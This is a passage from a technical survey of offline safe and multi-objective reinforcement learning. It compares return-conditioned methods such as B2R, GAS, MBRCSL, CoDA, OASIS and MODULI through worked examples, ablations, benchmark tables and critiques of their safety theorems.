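After the shift, the label at each step equals $\kappa$ minus the cost so far. This depends only on past costs, but it also limits future cost, because the filter keeps only runs whose total cost is at most $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 4 and a run in the training set has incurred a cost of 3, it can incur at most 1 more. When the policy receives a label of 1, it therefore imitates actions that stayed within the remaining budget.

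Su and colleagues removed the parts of B2R one at a time, again on nine tasks:

- **No shift.** Costs rose on nearly every task, often above the limit, while rewards stayed the same. Su and colleagues expected this because the shift leaves the reward labels alone. That isn't a sufficient reason, since changing any input can change the policy's actions.
- **No filter.** Costs rose markedly and varied more between seeds, with slightly more reward on some tasks. If the rest of the procedure stayed the same, a run that cost 30 would have carried a label of 10, which is false on either reading. This test therefore combines the effect of unsafe examples with that of false labels.
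- **Ordinary position encoding.** B2R's transformer encodes how far apart two steps are. Encoding each step's absolute position instead led to higher costs and lower rewards on several tasks.

None of these tests removed the cost input. Comparison with a policy trained on the same safe trajectories with only a reward target would show how much the countdown contributes.

### Results on 38 tasks

Su and colleagues tested B2R on all 38 DSRL tasks with three cost limits, three seeds and 20 episodes per setting. The table compares it with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). Costs are again relative to the limit, and rewards are on a scale of about 0 to 1.

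| Tasks | CDT reward | CDT cost | CDT tasks within limit | B2R reward | B2R cost | B2R tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Safety-Gymnasium robot tasks | 0.54 | 1.06 | 9 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 19 |
| 8 Bullet robot tasks | 0.68 | 1.04 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 9 driving tasks | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 9 |

B2R stayed within the limit on 35 tasks and CDT on 21. B2R gave up reward to do this on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks it had both higher reward and lower cost than CDT. Imitating safe trajectories earned average rewards of only 0.34, 0.52 and 0.18 in the three groups, so B2R gets reward as well as safety from its filtered data. B2R exceeded the limit on three tasks, all of which involved circling, and Su and colleagues attribute this to datasets in which high reward comes with high cost.

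"Within the limit" refers to an average over three limits, which can hide a violation. On the easysparse driving task, B2R's average cost was 0.70, but in a separate breakdown its cost at a limit of 20 was 1.08.

The baseline's scores are also unstable. On the driving task mediummean, CDT's cost was 0.75 in the main comparison and 1.92 in a second experiment that also averaged over three limits. The second experiment tested whether CDT would do as well as B2R if it aimed for a cost below the true limit. With a target at 70 percent of that limit, its cost on mediummean was still 1.85, compared with 0.63 for B2R. On the Bullet task CarCircle, however, CDT with a lowered target matched B2R's reward of 0.71 at a slightly lower cost.

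Tighter limits leave fewer trajectories to learn from. With only 5 percent of the safe trajectories, B2R's cost rose to about 2.4 times the limit on two of four tasks. With 20 percent, both were back within it. (Mediummean showed the opposite pattern, with a cost of 0.33 at 5 percent and 2.57 at 20 percent, so some of this is probably noise.)

### The loss of the cost dial

B2R breaks the link between the initial reward and cost labels, but only by giving every trajectory the same initial cost label. A policy trained for a limit of 10 has only seen episodes that start with a cost label of 10, so a user can't reliably lower the limit to 2. Lowering the reward target would probably lower the cost too, since the two are still linked in the safe trajectories, but the user still couldn't set them independently.

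The filter and the shift both depend on $\kappa$, so basic B2R needs a new training run for each limit. To avoid this, Su and colleagues also tried preparing the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merging the three sets and training one policy on them. A trajectory with a cost of 5 then appears three times with different labels, all of which are true if the label is read as a budget.

The combined policy performed about as well as separate ones on three tasks. The table shows its average costs in their original units, calculated from the reported ratios.

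| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| easysparse | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| BallCircle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| AntVelocity | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

The cost rises with the limit, but on two tasks it rises much less than the limit does. The separate policies for BallCircle were less predictable. The policy trained for a limit of 40 had an average cost of 6.4, lower than the 8.1 of the policy trained for a limit of 10, and both earned a reward of 0.65. When the label is a budget, the policy may incur any cost up to the limit, so a user who wants a particular cost level needs the label to be treated as an exact target. Su and colleagues tested the combined policy only at the three limits it was trained on.

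### What the safety theorem assumes

Su and colleagues also offer a safety guarantee. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the highest possible cost of one step. The theorem gives

$$\Pr[C(\tau) \leq \kappa] \geq 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(\delta - \sigma H)^2}{2 H C_{\max}^2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \leq \kappa - (\delta - \sigma H),$$

where $\sigma$ limits the average error in the policy's "implicit" prediction of each step's cost and $\delta$ is a safety margin. It assumes that the labels start at $\kappa$ and count down correctly, that $\sigma H$ is less than $\delta$, and that the predicted costs add up to at most $\kappa - \delta/2$.

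The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, since it supposes that training has already produced a policy that plans to stay within the limit and predicts its costs well. A user cannot check this directly, because the policy outputs actions, not cost predictions. The theorem of Bai and colleagues requires joint coverage, a stronger condition on the data, but it derives the policy's accuracy instead of assuming it.

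The stated assumptions also don't imply the result. Suppose $\kappa = 10$, $\delta = 4$ and $\sigma H = 3$. The policy may then predict a total cost of 8 and underestimate by 3, so the true average is 11, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 9. The proof adds the assumption that prediction errors average zero. Even then, its argument for the probability bound shows only that the cost stays below $\kappa + \delta/2$, which is 12 in this example.

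Even if the theorem held as stated, its guarantee would be weak. With 200 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and a limit of 10, the formula gives a 63 percent chance of staying within the limit in the best case, where the policy correctly predicts no cost at all. The benchmark results are much better evidence for B2R than the theorem is.

### Budgets for single actions and for several costs

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, apply the budget interpretation to actions instead of trajectories. They estimate the lowest average cost that any policy could achieve after an action, and allow the action if this estimate is within the remaining budget. The policy then maximizes reward among the allowed actions. An action from a high-cost trajectory can therefore be allowed under a small budget if a lower-cost continuation exists.

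They also point out that subtracting actual costs from a budget works in a deterministic environment but not in a noisy one. Suppose the average cost must stay within 5, and an unavoidable first step costs 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise. The average is only 2, but after the unlucky outcome the remaining budget is −15 and no action can meet it. For noisy environments, Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity instead of the exact remainder. B2R has a related weakness. Its training labels are never negative, so once the policy exceeds its budget, it receives values that did not appear in training.

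With several costs, a program could raise each label separately. A run with costs of 3 and 7 can truthfully be labeled with the limits (3, 20), (15, 7) or (15, 20), so relabeling would add many combinations of limits to the training data. This could be useful because Ni, You and colleagues (2026) found that CDT, when given several cost limits at once, committed severe violations if the combination lay outside its training data. Their paper, *CORMA*, instead addresses the problem by choosing the reward target more carefully. A separate network for each limit predicts how much reward is feasible, and the system combines the predictions into one target.

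### GAS

In another approach, a program draws a new limit for every training example, so that one policy can serve all limits. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, do this as follows:

1. From each step of a trajectory, add up the reward and the cost to every later step, not just to the end. This turns one trajectory into many overlapping segments.
2. Draw a reward label within 10 percent of the segment's true reward, above or below. Draw a cost label between its true cost and the maximum cost.
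3. Use these labels to train two *goal functions*. One estimates the best reward achievable from a state within the cost label, and the other estimates the cost that goes with it.
4. Train the policy by imitation, giving more weight to actions from segments that beat the estimated reward. Ignore examples whose estimated cost reaches or exceeds the label.

If a segment earned a reward of 50 at a cost of 5 and the maximum cost is 100, its cost label falls between 5 and 100 and its reward label between 45 and 55. The cost label is always true if it is read as a budget, because the segment never cost more than its label. If the reward label is read as "at least this much", it is true about half the time and otherwise overstates the reward by up to 10 percent.

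The cost draw also works as a filter, because only segments that cost 6 or less can receive a label of 6. But it only partly removes the correlation between the labels, which would fall from 1 to about 0.66 in the dataset of slow and fast runs with a maximum cost of 10. Slow runs would receive cost labels well above their actual costs, and no run would receive the label (80, 2).

Liu, Li and colleagues emphasize that the relabeled values don't guide the policy directly, but the policy does take them as inputs, alongside the two estimated goals. As a safeguard, the segments' true rewards determine how strongly the policy imitates each action.

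The goal functions use *expectile regression*, which estimates a value between the average and the maximum. A setting $\alpha$ controls how close the estimate is to the maximum. Suppose two equally common segments have the same labels but rewards of 50 and 55. The estimate is 52.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 54 at the default of 0.8, and 54.95 at 0.99. At the default, the policy gives the better segment four times the weight of the other.

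The narrow range of reward labels limits what the goal functions can correct. A reward label of 80 can come only from segments that earned between about 73 and 89. If no segment earned that much within the cost label, the functions have no example of the request and must generalize. The ablations fit this account:

- **Relabeling.** Without it, the policy stayed within the cost limit only for a narrow band of reward targets. With it, the policy stayed safe as the target rose, and a wider range of reward labels made it more robust. The wider range includes more false labels, so strict truth isn't what makes relabeling useful here.
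- **Expectile setting.** At 0.5 the method performed much like CDT. It did well from 0.6 to 0.9, but at 0.99 it broke the limit on DroneRun, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to lucky segments.
- **Segments.** Using only whole remainders of trajectories gave worse results almost everywhere and led to violations under tight limits.
- **Sampling.** Half of each batch comes from the top 10 percent of rewards at each cost level. On DroneCircle, any share up to 40 percent worked about as well.

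On eight Bullet tasks with tight limits (10 to 30 percent of the maximum cost), GAS had an average reward of 0.66 and an average cost of 0.67 times the limit. CDT had a similar reward, 0.67, but its cost was 1.12 times the limit. With loose limits (70 to 90 percent), GAS had a reward of 0.86 and CDT 0.80, and both stayed within the limit. GAS stayed within its tight limits on the three circling tasks where B2R failed, although most of its limits there were looser than B2R's.

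A single training run covers every limit, so the user can still choose the cost limit after training. The effect of changing the limit alone is harder to judge, because Liu, Li and colleagues usually raised the reward target together with it. CarRun is an exception, with a reward target of 572 throughout. Its reward stayed at 0.99, while its cost rose from about a fifth of the tight limits to about two thirds of the much larger loose ones. This is independent control if the cost label is read as an exact target, but a user who meant it as a budget gets extra cost for no extra reward.

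Raising the cost labels also helps GAS join parts of different runs. In the doorway example, a policy with exact labels switches to run B only if the remaining target at the doorway is (40, 1). GAS can also label B's ending (40, 6), so it can switch after a request for (80, 7) as well. The raised labels don't solve the problem of choosing run A at the start, where only whole runs have the right length. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that GAS selects better segments from the safe data but does not build new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe ones.

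## Joining recorded parts and generating new trajectories

*Stitching* joins parts of different trajectories into behavior that no single recording shows. Unlike relabeling, it can therefore add new outcomes to the data.

Suppose two runs pass through the same state halfway through the episode. The first has a (reward, cost) of (10, 1) before that state and (40, 8) after it. The second has (40, 8) before and (10, 1) after. Both total (50, 9), so they appear as a single point on a plot of total reward against total cost. Swapping the parts after the shared state gives two new trajectories, with totals of (20, 2) and (80, 16).

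| | Ending (10, 1) | Ending (40, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning (10, 1) | (20, 2), new | (50, 9), recorded |
| Beginning (40, 8) | (50, 9), recorded | (80, 16), new |

Stitching lets the user choose among three outcomes instead of one. But the three lie on a straight line, with every 30 extra units of reward bringing 7 extra units of cost, so the user can't set reward and cost independently.

### When a join improves the trade-off

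When two runs exchange endings, the sum of their returns stays the same. Here both the recorded pair and the new pair add up to (100, 18). So if one join beats both recordings on both returns, the other must be worse than both. In the earlier doorway example, the good join was (80, 2) and the bad one was (30, 11).

The doorway join was so good because run A had the better beginning on both returns and run B had the better ending on both. In the new example, neither half is better on both returns, because the higher-cost half has 30 more reward but also 7 more cost, whether it comes first or second.

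A join can also help if the extra reward per unit of extra cost differs between the two halves. Suppose the costly ending is worth only (20, 8), and the recordings contain an all-cheap run at (20, 2) and an all-costly run at (60, 16). A policy that picks one of the two at random averages (40, 9). Joining the costly beginning to the cheap ending gives (50, 9), which is 10 more reward for the same cost, because the extra cost is incurred in the first half, where it yields more reward.

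If the trade-off rate between returns is the same at every stage, more joins don't help to set the returns independently. An episode with ten stages, each offering the same two options, has 1,024 ways to join the parts but only 11 different outcomes, all on one line.

### Why return conditioning cannot join runs

As in the doorway example, no recorded run starts with the joined trajectory's total as its label. Both runs in the opening example start with (50, 9), so a policy given the target (20, 2) may act as it would for (50, 9) and take the costly beginning half the time. The remaining target is then (−20, −6), which matches nothing in the data.

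Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove two theorems about this failure for a single return. The theorem for transformers uses a similar example with two decisions, each between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns nothing. One recorded run takes the good action only at the first decision and the other only at the second, so both earn 1, although 2 is possible. Zhou and colleagues assume that a transformer responds to an unfamiliar history with a mixture of its responses to recorded histories that end in the same state. Under that assumption, a transformer asked for 2 sometimes takes the bad first action, however much history it can see. A real network might generalize better than they assume.

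The other theorem doesn't need the assumption. It covers policies that see only the current state and the return-to-go, and its proof uses two environments that require different actions but produce the same training examples. The shortest version has one state, two steps and a choice between left and right.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that earn 1 | right, then left | left, then left |
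| Recorded runs | left-left and right-right | left-right and right-left |
| First-step examples (return-to-go, action) | (1, left), (1, right) | (1, left), (1, right) |
| Second-step examples | (1, left), (0, right) | (1, left), (0, right) |
| Best first action | right | left |

If the policy goes left with probability $p$ when the target is a return of 2, it loses $p$ on average at the first step in environment 1 and $1 - p$ in environment 2, so it loses at least half a point in one of them. This happens even though the data include every action at every step. The individual rewards would show which environment is which, but the training examples leave them out. A dynamic programming method uses those rewards and can find the best actions in both environments.

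### Simulating whole episodes

Zhou and colleagues repair the data instead of the policy. Their method, MBRCSL, generates joined trajectories and then applies ordinary return conditioning to them:

1. Train a dynamics model that predicts the next state and reward, and an imitator that copies the recorded actions without any target.
2. Start from a recorded initial state and let the imitator act inside the dynamics model until the episode ends.
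3. Keep the simulated episode if its predicted return is higher than any in the dataset.
4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the kept episodes alone.

The second step joins parts of different recorded runs. The imitator has no target to follow, so it can reach a state that two runs share the way one run did and leave it the way the other did.

The first test of MBRCSL was in a maze. Half the recordings reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half covered only the first part of the direct route. The best recorded return was 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, while a Decision Transformer averaged 57.2.

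They also tested three robot arm tasks. Each recording shows only one phase of a task, such as opening a drawer or taking an object out of it. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Imitator alone | MBRCSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 0% | 7% | 48% |
| Closed drawer | 0% | 38% | 51% |
| Blocked drawer | 0% | 61% | 68% |

On the blocked drawer task, the imitator already joined the two phases most of the time, so simulation and selection added little. They added much more on the pick-and-place task, where the success rate fell to zero when Zhou and colleagues replaced either the dynamics model or the imitator with a simpler network.

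Selecting the highest predicted returns also favors episodes for which the dynamics model predicted overly good outcomes. In a noisy environment, it would also favor episodes whose returns were high by chance. Zhou and colleagues leave such environments as an open problem.

Simulated episodes follow the behavior policy, so a join that requires many rare choices stays rare. In the earlier example with two branches, a simulator would need about ten billion 20-step episodes to produce one high return. Simulating that many episodes is easier than running them on a robot, but still impractical.

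The filter would also need to change for a user with two targets. In the opening example, an imitator without memory produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. A filter that keeps only rewards above 50 discards (20, 2) and keeps (80, 16), the outcome with the highest cost. To give the user a choice of trade-offs, the program would have to keep episodes that fill empty parts of the reward-cost plot, whatever their reward.

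### Relabeling with learned values

A program can also teach a policy to join runs without generating any new behavior. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train a critic to estimate $\hat V(s)$, the reward still obtainable from state $s$. They then go backward through each trajectory and compute new returns-to-go:

$$\tilde R_t = r_t + \max\big(\tilde R_{t+1},\, \hat V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

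If the critic estimates that a better continuation exists than the recorded one, the label assumes the better one.

Considering only the rewards in the opening example, the best continuation from the shared state earns 40. The run that earned 40 before that state and 10 after it was originally labeled 50 at the start, and its new label is 40 + max(10, 40) = 80. If a user asks for 80, the policy copies the beginning of that run, reaches the shared state with 40 left to earn, and then copies the other run's ending.

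The poor ending keeps its label of 10, so the policy doesn't learn to follow it when the remaining target is 40. This is an advantage over the Constrained Decision Transformer's augmentation, which inflates the labels of both good and bad stretches.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on mazes designed to require stitching. The critic comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an established pessimistic algorithm designed to keep its estimates below the true values. The table compares the policies on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

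| Maze | Decision Transformer | CQL | Relabeled | Relabeled with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 94.7 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 41.8 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 2.3 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

Relabeling improved the Decision Transformer on all three mazes, but at first the model still performed well below the critic used to relabel its data. One reason is that the critic discounts later rewards while the recorded returns are undiscounted, so the critic's estimates are too low to replace many labels. Discounting the labels as well largely closed the gap. Yamagata and colleagues chose a different discount factor for the large maze and say they assumed access to the environment for tuning, so the last column isn't a purely offline result.

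In another test, they removed the best trajectories from a set of recordings of a one-legged robot. The ordinary Decision Transformer never outperformed the best remaining trajectory. With relabeling, it did so when they had removed the top 40 or 50 percent.

The method fails if the critic is too optimistic, because taking the maximum selects overestimates and passes them back to all earlier steps. This happened with a walking robot that received its whole reward at the end of the episode. Relabeling lowered its score from 51.6 to 29.6, and a more pessimistic critic raised it to only 46.9.

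### Reward and cost from different continuations

Yamagata and colleagues consider only reward. Adding a cost introduces a new problem, because the best remaining reward and the lowest remaining cost may belong to different continuations.

From the shared state in the opening example, the two endings have remaining reward and cost of (40, 8) and (10, 1). A program that computes the highest reward and the lowest cost separately would combine them into (40, 1), which neither ending achieves.

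| Beginning | Outcomes that joining can produce | Label from separate values |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (20, 2) or (50, 9) | (50, 2) |
| (40, 8) | (50, 9) or (80, 16) | (80, 9) |

Neither pair in the last column is reachable, although each number is reachable on its own. Treating the cost as an upper limit doesn't help, because no join earns 50 at a cost of 2 or less. A policy trained on these labels would follow the low-cost beginning and arrive at the shared state with (40, 1) left. It would then have to miss the reward target or exceed the cost limit, and the labels don't determine which.

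The remedy is to compute the best reward *for a given remaining budget* $b$. In a deterministic environment,

$$V(s, b) = \max_{a:\; c(s,a) \leq b} \Big[ r(s,a) + V\big(s',\, b - c(s,a)\big) \Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and an action with no affordable continuation counts as minus infinity. At the shared state, a budget of 1 gives a value of 10 and a budget of 8 gives 40. The cheap beginning then gets the label (20, 2) for a budget of 2 and (50, 9) for a budget of 9, both of which joining can produce. GAS's goal functions estimate a similar quantity. But the critic now has to learn a value for every budget, and the data may contain few examples of the tight ones.

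### Swapping independent parts of a state

Two runs can be joined in sequence only at a state that both visited. Runs that share no state can still be combined if the environment has parts that don't affect each other.

For example, a warehouse might have a robot arm that earns reward for sorting parcels and a cart that incurs cost for bumping into shelves. On hurried days the arm is fast and the cart is reckless, for a total reward of 80 and a total cost of 8. On quiet days the arm is slow and the cart is careful, for a reward of 20 and a cost of 2. Combining the fast arm with the careful cart gives a reward of 80 and a cost of 2, which relabeling could not supply in the earlier dataset of slow and fast runs.

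Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, developed a method of this kind called CoDA. It recombines single transitions, and the result is valid if each part's next state depends only on its own state and action:

$$P(s_1', s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2) = P(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\; P(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2).$$

The condition has to hold in both recorded transitions and in the new one. If the arm reaches over the aisle in one recording and the cart is in that spot in the other, the arm and cart would collide in the new transition, and neither recording shows what would happen next. But the condition is *local*, so an occasional collision elsewhere in the data doesn't rule out the method.

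*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the general method. The program changes some parts of a recorded situation, leaves the others alone and predicts new values for whatever depends on the changed parts. When the parts are independent, it can copy those values from another recording instead. Relabeling goals in hindsight is a special case in which the parts are independent in every situation.

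The number of combinations grows very quickly. Pitis and colleagues recorded 2,000 transitions in a simulated world of moving shapes. They calculate that if 80 percent of the transitions involve no collision and each contains four separate parts, recombination could produce 1,600⁴, or about 6.5 trillion, transitions. These would still contain at most 6,400 different movements of single parts. Recombination produces new combinations of recorded behaviors, but it can't add a way of driving that the cart never used in the recordings.

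To test the independence condition, they used the extra transitions to train a model that predicts the next state. Adding 35,000 recombined transitions that accounted for collisions substantially reduced the model's error on new data. The error fell only slightly when the program treated all the parts as independent even during collisions. The successful version used the simulator to identify which parts were interacting, information that a real dataset wouldn't normally contain.

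Swapping parts works in the warehouse example because the correlation between the arm's speed and the careless driving of the cart came from the behavior policy, not from physics. Parts can't be swapped when the two returns share a physical cause. In the velocity tasks, a transition that combined the reward from a fast run with the cost from a slow one would require the robot to have two velocities at once. The speed and energy rewards in MO-HalfCheetah can't be separated either.

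A critic can be trained on single recombined transitions, but a return-conditioned policy needs longer stretches in which the parts never interact. If the parts interact at 20 percent of steps, and each step is independent of the last, only about 1 percent of 20-step stretches contain no interaction.

MoCoDA, a 2022 extension by Pitis and colleagues, adds a learned dynamics model with the same division into parts. It uses the model to predict the next state from recombined states and actions, instead of copying it from the data. This lets it handle overlapping parts, and the programmer can choose which combinations to generate. The predictions can be wrong, though, whereas each copied part's movement was recorded in the data.

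### Generating data for a cost limit

A generative model can learn what trajectories look like and produce new ones. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to replace a poor dataset with a better one for a particular cost limit.

The first approach, giving more weight to useful trajectories, worked when the dataset covered the whole range of reward and cost. It failed on a "tempting" dataset, which had many high-reward, high-cost trajectories and few safe ones. The toy datasets with rare and missing combinations differed in the same way.

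OASIS uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at a time. Yao and colleagues train it on short sequences of states, each labeled with its reward and cost. They hide the label for a quarter of the sequences, so the network learns to work with and without a request. To generate data, the program does the following:

1. Take a starting state from the dataset and fill the rest of the sequence with noise.
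2. Choose a cost request that suits the limit and a reward request based on the recorded rewards.
3. Remove the noise step by step, keeping the starting state fixed. At each step, the network estimates the noise with the request and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference.
4. Use an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that leads from one state to the next, to fill in the actions.
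5. Use learned reward and cost models to label each transition.

An existing critic-based algorithm, BCQ-Lag, then learns a policy from the generated data. Yao and colleagues also ran the same algorithm on the original tempting data, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the data. Costs are relative to a limit of 20, and rewards are relative to the best in the dataset.

| Task | Reward, original data | Cost, original data | Reward, generated data | Cost, generated data |
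|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Policies trained on the data OASIS generated stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks. On BallCircle and CarCircle, they lost hardly any reward. On DroneRun, the policy earned only 13 percent of the best recorded reward, so it was not very useful, but none of the other eight methods compared was safe on that task. On CarRun, the Constrained Decision Transformer was also safe, with a reward of 0.96 at a cost of 0.67, so Yao and colleagues' claim that only OASIS learned safe and rewarding policies is too strong.

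A simpler generative model, a variational autoencoder, produced nearly the same data whatever reward and cost Yao and colleagues requested. Policies trained on its output broke the cost limit on five of the six tasks. With OASIS, the average reward and cost of the generated data changed with the request. In CarCircle, where the car earns reward near a circle and incurs cost outside two boundaries, requesting low cost put the generated positions inside the boundaries, and requesting more reward moved them closer to the circle.

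This is evidence that a user can steer the generator, but the final policy does not take targets as input. It is trained for the limit used to generate its data. To get a policy with two adjustable targets, someone would have to generate data for many pairs of target values and train a target-conditioned policy on them.

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit. They assume that some request makes the generator produce nearly the states that the best safe policy would visit, and that the inferred actions are close to that policy's actions. Because the bound assumes a generator that can already produce the right behavior, it can't show whether a given dataset is good enough to train one, or which request to use.

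### Planning for preferences missing from the data

The MODULI method of Yuan and colleagues also uses a diffusion model, but as a planner instead of a source of training data. The model takes the current state, a preference and a vector of returns and generates a short sequence of future states, from which an inverse dynamics model infers the action to take. The user can therefore change the preference after training.

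The program has to choose which returns to request along with the preference. As with PEDA, requesting the highest recorded return on every objective is unrealistic, so Yuan and colleagues rescale each trajectory's returns by the lowest and highest returns among trajectories with nearly the same preference. Requesting the maximum then means roughly requesting returns as good as the best recorded under that preference.

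On expert MO-Walker2d data, this raised the hypervolume from 2.70 million to 5.20 million. The problem of separate values could still arise, because the maxima could come from different trajectories within the group, but trajectories with such similar preferences should differ little.

If a preference is missing from the data, there is no group to compare with, and the planner tends to reproduce the nearest recorded behavior. To correct this, Yuan and colleagues train a second network, the *slider*, to learn how the planner's output changes with the preference:

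$$\epsilon^*(x, \omega) \approx \frac{\epsilon(x, \omega + \Delta\omega) - \epsilon(x, \omega - \Delta\omega)}{2\,\Delta\omega},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the planner's estimate of the noise in the sequence $x$. For a missing preference, the program starts from the nearest recorded one and adds the slider's output, multiplied by the distance between the two.

This amounts to extending a trend in a straight line. Suppose that, in the recordings, a robot's stride lengthens from 70 to 80 centimeters as the weight on speed rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Extending that trend to a weight of 0.95 gives a stride of 90 centimeters, which may be right or may make the robot fall.

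The Narrow datasets test this kind of extrapolation because they lack the 15 percent of trajectories at each end of the preference range. The table compares MODULI with MORvS, the better of two PEDA agents on these data. *Return deviation* measures how far the returns achieved for the missing preferences are from the best returns predicted by a separate network, which Yuan and colleagues trained on the complete expert data. Lower values are better.

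| Narrow expert data | Hypervolume (millions), MORvS | Hypervolume (millions), MODULI | Return deviation, MORvS | Return deviation, MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant | 6.06 | 6.36 | 370 | 250 |
| MO-HalfCheetah | 5.46 | 5.76 | 290 | 170 |
| MO-Hopper (two objectives) | 19.8 | 20.4 | 1,370 | 2,420 |
| MO-Swimmer | 0.0310 | 0.0321 | 39 | 10 |
| MO-Walker2d | 4.85 | 5.10 | 1,450 | 280 |
| MO-Hopper (three objectives) | 33,200 | 33,700 | 2,240 | 2,380 |

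MODULI had the higher hypervolume on all six tasks, but its return deviation was worse on both versions of MO-Hopper, so its outcomes there covered more of the possible returns overall but matched the missing preferences less well. With the Shattered data, whose three gaps lie inside the preference range, MODULI had the lower deviation on all six tasks. This fits the expectation that filling a gap is easier than going beyond the edge of the range, although MODULI scored low on Yang and colleagues' separate measure of preference matching on the Shattered MO-Hopper data.

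Those comparisons test the whole design, but Yuan and colleagues also removed only the slider on nine Narrow datasets, and most results got worse. They describe the extension at the two ends as slight even with the slider.

### Requested labels and computed labels

A generator doesn't always produce what the program requested. Suppose a program requests (80, 2) and gets a sequence with returns of (60, 5). If the program keeps the requested label, the new example is no more accurate than a relabeled recording, and the policy will learn to exceed the limit when a user asks for a cost of 2. If the program instead computes the label from the sequence, the result is a correct example of how to reach (60, 5).

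OASIS and MBRCSL both compute their labels with learned models, and MBRCSL does so by adding up predicted rewards. These models are least reliable for unfamiliar states, which the generator is supposed to supply. If no recording entered a certain corridor, the cost model's training data has no examples from it, and the model may predict a cost of zero there.

The generated states also need checking. An inverse dynamics model returns an action for any two states, even if no action leads from one to the other. If the robot in a generated trajectory jumps two meters in a tenth of a second, the model still returns some action, and the cost model may label the jump safe. A program could test each inferred action with a forward dynamics model and discard sequences in which the predicted next state doesn't match the generated one. Yao and colleagues' published generation procedure has no such step,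 and they judge the data by the policy's performance in the real environment.

CoDA copies real movements, so it mainly has to check that the parts don't interact. MBRCSL predicts each state from the action before it, which avoids unexplained jumps, but small errors can add up over a long episode. Relabeling with learned values keeps the recorded transitions, so only the labels can be wrong. MODULI acts on its plans rather than adding them to a training set, so an impossible plan shows up as a poor outcome in the environment, which may be too late if the task is dangerous.

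Text generation avoids the problem of impossible dynamics because the generated answer is the outcome. *Rewards-in-Context*, a 2024 method for language models, puts scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness into the prompt and trains the model to produce the answer that earned them. It then requests high combinations of scores, generates new answers, scores them with the reward models and trains on the better ones, labeled with the scores they achieved. If the prompt requests 0.9 for both qualities and the answer scores 0.8 and 0.6, the method labels the answer with 0.8 and 0.6. These labels match the reward models' scores exactly, but those scores can differ from a human reader's judgment, especially for answers unlike those the reward models were trained on.
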